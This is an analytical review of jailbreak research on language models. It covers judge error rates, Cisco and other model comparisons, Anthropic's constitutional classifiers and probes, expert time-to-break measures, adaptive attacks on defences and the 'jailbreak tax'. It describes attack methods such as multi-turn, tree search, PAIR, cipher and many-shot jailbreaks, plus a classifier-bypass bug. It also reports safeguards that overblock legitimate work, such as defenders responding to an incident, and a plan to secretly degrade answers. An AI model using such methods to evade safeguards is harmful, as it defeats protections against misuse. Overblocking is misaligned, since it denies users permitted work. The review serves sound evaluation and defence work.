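TPR (true positive rate) is the share of successful jailbreaks that the judge correctly flags, here 90%, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of failed ones it wrongly flags, here 3%. With this judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured jailbreak rate of 3%, and a model with a true rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 46.5%. Judge errors therefore shrink the apparent gap between safe and unsafe models. A model that is really 50 times as vulnerable as another (50% against 1%) would appear only 12 times as vulnerable.

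A judge often makes different errors on different models, which can change how the models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true jailbreak success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. In practice, another team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Researchers have also found that language models favour their own output when they act as judges.

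The remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's answers and publish the judge's error rates for each model. Few jailbreak studies do this.

### Cisco's tests of open and closed models

Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, has run two broad comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also used an attacker model that adapted to the target's replies over a conversation. A language model judged the results. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 14 closed models, one of them in two settings, in *Proprietary Problems*. They used 2,006 single prompts for each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table lists all the open-weight models and some of the closed ones.

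| Model | Weights | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 34.2% | 88.3% |
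| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | Closed | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Most models were much worse at resisting attacks spread over a conversation than single prompts. GPT-5.4 resisted single prompts almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude. Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks on open-weight models as two to ten times as successful as single-turn attacks, though their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5.

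The gap reflects more than the effect of conversation. An attacker who can send several messages could always send the single prompt and stop, so a multi-turn test of the same requests should never produce a lower rate. But the rates for Amazon's three Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test, so the two tests must also differ in their requests or in some other way.

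Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low jailbreak rate in multi-turn attacks to Google's emphasis on safety. They may be right, but the model they tested has only a billion parameters, far fewer than most of the others, and may be too weak to follow a long conversation through to a harmful answer. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest rates in the study of closed models, which doesn't fit their explanation.

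The result for Grok is the clearest in either study, because Conley and Chang changed only whether reasoning was switched on. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. Models faced more than 450 attacks each on average, so chance can't explain a difference that large. Infosecurity Magazine reported the result backwards, saying that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable.

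The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. Cisco's researchers drew some of the 2026 prompts from ones that already had high success rates, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how common harm is in the real world. Single prompts most often produced hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so most of what got through was far less dangerous than help with nerve agents. In the 2025 study, a model also failed if it revealed its system prompt. Conley and Chang used the success labels in Cisco's existing data without judging the answers again.

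Cisco also has a commercial interest in these results. Chang and colleagues ran their tests with part of AI Defense, a Cisco product, and mention the value of professional AI security solutions in the paper's disclaimer. In its summary of the second study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model, then names the same product. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, especially of the high success rates, which help Cisco sell protection. It is a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, because Cisco can sell protection for any of these models.

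### Three Claude models and five judges

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has the most careful judging of the recent tests. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and, later, Fable 5.1. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an uncensored open-weight model played the attacker.

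A fast scoring model first picked out the apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted a success only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed 99–100% of the answers it reviewed, so the result depended on a single vote. The new panel is better balanced but still uneven, with GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5% of the answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

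The panel rejected a large share of the apparent successes. For one attack on Opus 4.8, it confirmed only 15.5% of those the scoring model had flagged, so using the scoring model alone would have given a success rate more than six times as high.

All three models faced two kinds of attack: a tree search, in which the attacker tries several wordings and develops the promising ones, and a single persuasive message.

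| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both, at least 4 of 5 judges | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Both, at least 1 of 5 judges | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Both, all 5 judges | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
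| Persuasive message, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 was the most resistant model under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and better if the rule requires three or more. Older techniques such as encodings and stock personas hardly worked any more. In almost 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

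Much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from not replying. When Franco counted only the attempts that received a reply, the attack's success rate against Fable 5 was close to its rate against Opus 4.8. Not replying prevents harm as well as a refusal does, but failing to reply often may also frustrate honest users, which this study didn't measure.

The newest of the three models was the least resistant, which suggests that developers can't assume an update is as safe as the version before it. But Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker would also have raised its jailbreak success rates. He considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. He hasn't repeated the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

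Franco's rates are probably too low in one respect, because successes that the first scoring model missed never reached the judges. They could be too high in another, because no one has checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small sample and found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with something like a refusal or a warning, then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that read only the first lines would have misclassified these answers.

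The tree search failed on more than 90% of the requests for each model, so Franco's description of the models as "reliably breakable" is an exaggeration for an attacker with one particular request. It is fair for an attacker with a list of requests, because some will work and the whole process is automatic.

### Seven small models and two judges

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the choice of judge can change a ranking. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One judge checked the answers for refusal phrases. The other, the language model Phi-4, classified them by content as harmful, partly harmful, refusal or confused.

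| Model | Refusal phrases | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable model according to the first judge but the second most resistant according to the other. They disagreed partly because the first judge identified refusals from a list of phrases with straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often used curly ones. As a result, the judge counted at least 49 refusals as successful jailbreaks. Counting those 49 correctly would lower the model's jailbreak success rate from 40.8% to about 21%, close to the second judge's figure.

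The second judge has problems too. Nobody has validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. Most of the answers it counted as harmful were only partly harmful. It is also one of the seven models under test, so it judged its own answers. Mistral-7B did worst on both content measures by a wide margin, so that is the most reliable finding in the table.

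Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, but their study tested too few models to establish whether it does. Larger models tended to resist better (the rank correlation between size and success rate was −0.64), but with only seven models, a correlation that strong could easily be chance (p = 0.12). There were also plenty of exceptions, such as a 3-billion-parameter Llama that resisted better than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Conley and Chang found another exception among closed models, where multi-turn attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, half the rate for the full GPT-5.4.

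### How do Grok and Mistral's models compare?

The research non-profit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four closed models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. Cost is a more useful measure here than success rate because it includes the number of tries.

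Grok does much better on the security index of F5, which, like Cisco, sells security products. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place Grok 4.7 High third with 93.31 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 first with 98.00. Grok 4.7 High is a later version, so xAI may have improved the model. The index is also a different measure from FAR.AI's cost estimate and Cisco's rates.

| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
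| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Conley and Chang | 34.2% single-turn, 88.3% multi-turn |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Conley and Chang | 24.0% single-turn, 43.5% multi-turn |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Broke, while two of the four models held |
| Grok 4.7 High | F5 Labs | Third on the company's index |
| Mistral Large 2 | Chang and colleagues | 22.0% single-turn, 92.8% multi-turn |
| Mistral-7B | Niloy and Rahaman | 62.0% harmful or partly harmful, 8.8% harmful |
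| Mistral-7B | Dubey and colleagues | 99% of requests answered at least in part within 20 attempts |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Hossain and colleagues | StrongREJECT score of 0.64 out of 1 before any alteration |

Four teams using different requests and judges all found weak refusals in Mistral's models, and only one of those teams works for a company that sells protection. According to Chang and colleagues, Mistral itself lists as a limitation of Mistral Large 2 that it "does not have any moderation mechanisms". None of the teams in the table tested Mixtral, which probably powered one of the WormGPT bots, but the results for related models make it plausible that the bot's seller needed little more than a system prompt.

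The evidence on Grok is more mixed and depends on the version and settings. xAI's acceptable use policy forbids customers from jailbreaking the model but doesn't describe how well it resists. Customers would also have had trouble learning about the effect of reasoning. Cisco knew of no public benchmark or model card (a developer's description of its model) that captured a difference of this size between two settings.

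OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b refused 96.0% to 98.2% of the time in the company's own jailbreak tests. Chang and colleagues found that single-turn attacks on the model succeeded 6.4% of the time, which they consider roughly consistent with OpenAI's figure. Their multi-turn attacks succeeded 39.7% of the time, so a developer's refusal rate can be accurate for single prompts without covering the more successful multi-turn attacks.

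### Do closed models resist better?

Closed models resisted jailbreaks better than open-weight models in Cisco's multi-turn tests. The mean success rate of the attacks was 64% for the eight open-weight models and 28% for the 15 closed configurations. But Cisco tested the two groups in separate studies with different prompts, and most of the closed models were newer, so openness may not explain all of the difference.

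Open-weight and closed models overlap a great deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did worse than seven of the eight open-weight models, and gpt-oss-20b did better than Grok with or without reasoning. Single-prompt attacks succeeded more often against at least five of the closed configurations than against any open-weight model. Luo and Han's tests are a fairer comparison because they used the same requests and the same number of tries for every model. In those tests, 16 of the 19 attacks succeeded less often against Llama 2, an open-weight model, than against GPT-3.5, a closed one. The strongest attack succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models.

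A model's developer seems to matter more to its resistance than whether its weights are public, at least against text-only attacks. Anthropic's models ranked at or near the top for resistance in every recent comparison that included them. However, public weights let anyone who downloads them remove the model's refusals altogether, which none of these tests measured.

It is harder to tell whether a model's resistance comes from the model itself or from the safeguards around it. Conley and Chang say they measured the models themselves, without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, and Cisco also tests the models on its public leaderboard without added guardrails. But testers can be sure no filters are active only with open-weight models, because a company may filter all traffic to a closed model's API, and testers can't switch those filters off.

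Some of the evidence suggests that resistance comes from the model itself rather than from the filters around it. gpt-oss-20b resisted jailbreaks much better than Mistral Large 2, even though it had no company's filters around it. The jailbreak success rate for Grok fell by half when the model had time to reason, and it seems unlikely that xAI also changed its filters with that setting.

The evidence for the outer layers is more indirect. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of Franco's attempts, which he treats as the model declining to engage. A classifier could equally have blocked those requests, in which case it would account for most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search. FAR.AI's results also describe the whole system, since its test covers chemical, biological and cyber attacks, where a company has the most reason to add classifiers. To measure the model and its classifiers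 separately, someone would have to attack the same model with the classifiers on and then off, which only the developer or a tester it trusts can do.

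## How do commercial developers block jailbreaks, and do the blocks hold?

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Safety fine-tuning alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to more than 95%. Defences like these have increased the time specialists need to break the best-protected services from minutes to hours. But they cover only a few subjects and also block legitimate work, including some by people investigating attacks.

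### What each layer catches

Safety fine-tuning covers more subjects than other defenses. A developer can train a model to decline anything from racist abuse to bomb-making, while classifiers usually screen for a few kinds of request. Fine-tuning is vulnerable because the model that has to refuse also processes the attacker's text, which is written to prevent a refusal.

Sharma and colleagues rely on their output classifier to catch many-shot jailbreaking and optimised suffixes, which make a prompt look strange but leave the harmful answer readable. They use the input classifier mainly to protect the output classifier, by blocking requests that try to disguise the answer.

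They also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from red teamers, people who attack a system with its developer's permission to find its weaknesses. A version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. (The first figure is low probably because many red teamers had reworded the questions so heavily that they were asking for something else.)

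A classifier checks one conversation at a time, so it can miss someone who spreads a project over many harmless-looking conversations. Reviewing past use can reveal that pattern, as well as the many near-identical requests used in Best-of-N jailbreaking. But a review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer.

Banning an account makes the attacker start again elsewhere. This hinders someone who needs hundreds of tries, though not by much if they can buy another key. Developers also need another layer of defense to identify the right account to ban.

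Restricted access is the only layer based on who is asking. A penetration tester (someone a company hires to break into its systems) sends much the same requests as a criminal hacker, so Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it trusts to use it for defence.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Constitutional classifiers are named after the list of rules, or constitution, that Sharma and colleagues wrote in ordinary language. The rules cover harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and related harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A version of Claude without refusal training then writes questions and answers on these subjects. Each example gets its label from the rule it was based on, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

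Next, software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, while another model generates new attacks. The researchers also add harmless conversations written by contractors. When a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate new training data. The rules that describe harmless content are as important as those that describe harmful content, because without them a classifier can learn to block chemistry in general.

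The input classifier checks the whole request. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still generating it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with those of an unrestricted model. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unrestricted model's answers. The best report contained five answers that matched the unrestricted model's level of detail.

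One reported jailbreak at first appeared to succeed completely, but it was helped by a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Even with a good classifier, the surrounding software has to stop the output as soon as an answer is flagged.

The prototype was hard to break partly because it refused so much, about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused about 19 more conversations out of 5,000 ordinary ones (0.38 percentage points) and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This improved version watched only for chemical weapons. When its rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate of wrongful refusals was about 1.74%. The improved version's 95% success rate at blocking jailbreaks comes from automated tests, because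 the people who attacked the prototype never targeted it.

### The cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the earlier arrangement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found attacks that succeeded because each classifier saw only its own half of the exchange. Such attacks can make the model's answers much less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who can't check the answers would have trouble using them. The researchers worry more about the difference between the two scores, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

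They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more computation, so they put a check that needs less computation in front of it. This first check can be oversensitive because a flag sends the exchange to the exchange classifier instead of blocking it.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. The model has already computed its activations in order to write the answer, and the probe turns them into an estimate of harm:

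p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would take about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system combines both scores. The combination works well because the probe uses the model's internal state and the classifier uses the text, so they make different mistakes.

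Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Arrangement | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
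| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is beyond doubt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's cost at about 1% on top of running the model.

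The gain in security is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer arrangements together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The new arrangement also explains little of the fall in the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own copy of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

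No red teamer in the programme found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail. Specialists outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

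### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Weapons of mass destruction are an easier subject for a classifier than hacking, because few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. Security staff look for software flaws every day. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 and which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four categories.

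| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
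| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, reverse-engineering malware | Allow; a block is probably an error |

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that several widely available models can also find, so that defenders can fix them. It wants to block requests to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This dividing line will have to move as competitors' models improve. A classifier also can't easily estimate how hard a flaw is to find before the model has found it.

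Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin is much larger than in any earlier release. The company expected this to frustrate users but preferred it to withholding the model's other abilities.

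When the classifiers block a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users often still get an answer, so a mistaken block inconveniences them less than an outright refusal would. This design is sensible as long as the older model isn't dangerous on that subject.

The margin also means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may get answers only to harmless requests. Anthropic describes one technique, reported by Amazon researchers, as a jailbreak of this kind. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. The researchers' report led the US government to restrict Fable 5 for a time. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases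 but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's cyber restriction within days. SecurityWeek covered a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who published screenshots and said he had obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards.

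That reply defines "jailbreak" too narrowly. Getting past a safeguard counts as a jailbreak even if the result is harmless, and Anthropic's own account of the Amazon report describes a minor one. But the company is right that a minor jailbreak is very different from a universal one, and as of 30 June 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic says testers, including the US government and the AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

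### Who pays for the false positives?

The day after Fable 5 launched, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the service passed him to an older model. The question got a normal answer by the time he published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier, which now blocks many fewer harmless questions, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

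According to the same article, Anthropic had planned to secretly lower the quality of its answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival language models. It switched to the visible fallback after a day of protests. The original plan was worse because users might have relied on the degraded answers instead of complaining or going elsewhere, as they can when they see a block.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent users when attacks are rare. Suppose ten requests in every million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It will block nine or ten dangerous requests and about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks will be mistakes. A developer that banned every account after a single block would ban about 50 innocent users for each attacker, so it makes sense to answer a single flag with a fallback and to ban an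 account only after reviewing a pattern of use.

These systems block harmless requests more often on some topics than on others. A rate of 0.05% means one block in 2,000 requests, which most people would never notice. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. Averages over all traffic don't show this, because most users don't ask about chemistry.

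The clearest case of safeguards blocking defenders came while Hugging Face was dealing with a real attack. According to CBS News, the closed models that blocked its defenders' attempts to reverse-engineer the attack included Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists both incident response and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses. If the requests were what the investigators described, the block was an error by Anthropic's own standard.

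This one incident doesn't show that the margin does more harm than good, and nobody has published a count of the attacks it prevented. But the consequences were serious, and a wider margin makes such errors more likely. Vetted access would help defenders who get approval in advance. An organisation that applies on the day of an attack would need an answer within hours. Without one, its best option is an open-weight model, as it was for Hugging Face.

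### How long does an expert need?

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so it measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find one. The published times are below. Some of the comparisons come from a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
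|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows real progress, but the factor of about 40 overstates it a little. Much of the difference arises because the expert used an already public attack in the 10-minute test, while the seven-hour test required inventing a new one. Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

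The last row matters most for anyone judging a service by headlines about it. The same model can be hard to break on biological weapons and easy to break on almost everything else, because the developer has added classifiers for one subject. Davies points out that seemingly contradictory reports can therefore both be true. A company can publish strong results on the same day that users post screenshots of its model saying something toxic.

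Models are not much safer just because they are more capable. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing defences. Greater capability can even help an attacker if the model can interpret a language or encoding that its classifier can't.

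Developers have begun to guard against cyber misuse in a similar way, with similar results. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Like the 128 extra tokens at Anthropic, this problem came from how the company had set up the system and was separate from the quality of the classifier.

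A determined group can readily put in six or seven hours, and only one person needs to do the work if he shares what he finds. But the developer of a closed service can then repair the weakness, so how well a block holds depends on how quickly the developer learns of an attack as well as how long the attack took to find. Davies's team reports its attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and works with them on repairs. According to the AI Security Institute, this work has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

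### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, each with an attack chosen to suit it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The attacks came from automated searches, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

All 12 defences failed, most of them in over 90% of cases. Circuit breakers, which had stopped most single-message attacks in earlier tests, failed in every case. Two defences that add reminders to the prompt had failed about 1% of the time against a fixed set of attacks, but failed over 95% of the time in these tests. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

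These results are a strong argument against trusting a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks. They are weaker evidence about the classifiers on a service such as Claude. The study tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injections. Most of the filters were small models. The automated search also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a customer of a closed service wouldn't see. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take.

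The tests of Anthropic's classifiers come closer to the standard that Nasr and colleagues propose. Sharma and colleagues described the system to their red teamers, paid them for successes and let them revise a failed report. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but warn that adding more of them doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI disclose

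OpenAI has described a two-stage system for biology that resembles Anthropic's in outline. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a subject. OpenAI's first stage should be harder to fool, since an attacker would have to hide the whole topic, but it also sends every legitimate biology conversation to the second stage. OpenAI also trains its models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and has let the AI Security Institute attack GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and ChatGPT Agent.

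Google sells a proprietary filter called Model Armor to companies that build on language models. Outsiders can't examine how Google trained it. Nasr and colleagues got past it in more than 90% of cases when it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result concerns prompt injection, and it doesn't show which filters Google uses for its own Gemini app.

The evidence for xAI is thinner still. Nasr and colleagues criticise testing against a fixed set of known attacks, and they cite a 2025 xAI document as an example of it. xAI bans jailbreaking by contract, but the ban blocks nothing unless the company looks for breaches, and resellers of Grok have operated openly.

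Anthropic has published the most detail of the four on its training method, false positives and computing costs, but it measured most of the figures itself. The AI Security Institute is outside the companies, so its times would make a fairer comparison. However, it doesn't name the developers whose models took 30 minutes and five hours, so customers can't use those times to choose between services.

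## How much harm does a jailbreak enable, and how is its severity judged?

The number of hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards doesn't measure how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. A harmful answer gives an attacker a new ability only if it is correct, he can use it, and he couldn't have got the same help from a search engine or another model. Researchers have measured correctness fairly well, but there is much less evidence on what attackers gain, and most of it comes from companies that sell models.

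### The jailbreak tax

Only an expert can judge whether a jailbroken model's bomb instructions would work, and even an expert can't tell whether the same model would have written better ones without its safeguards. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. They made the models refuse either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning them.

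To test Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, researchers reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. Because rewording might also have made the problems harder, they wrote a parallel version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model still solved in that form.

They then applied eight attacks and calculated what they call the jailbreak tax:

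tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so failed attempts don't raise the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, had a tax of 91%, which means the jailbroken model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. The wrong answers can look convincing. One jailbroken model worked through a smuggler's earnings in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

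| Attack | Model and test | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics | 91% |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition mathematics | Over 80% |
| Translation; TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition mathematics | Over 40% |
| Most damaging attack | Claude 3.5 Haiku, reworded school mathematics | 26% |
| Average of 28 jailbreaks | Claude Haiku 4.5, five science tests | 33.1% |
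| Average of 28 jailbreaks | Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, five science tests | 7.7% |

An attack's success rate poorly predicted its "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. PAIR and TAP got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but many-shot jailbreaking, which often failed, barely reduced the accuracy of the answers it did get. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing also reduced accuracy only slightly, which agrees with the tests of altered open-weight models, which mostly kept their abilities.

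The last two rows come from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic tested five of its own models. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would. They found that the tax shrinks as models become more capable. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

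The two results are probably compatible, because the teams used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested hide the request in a cipher, and a more capable model is better at reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Unlike those 28, PAIR needs a second language model to rewrite the question. If the rewriting loses a number or changes the problem, a more capable target can't recover the original question.

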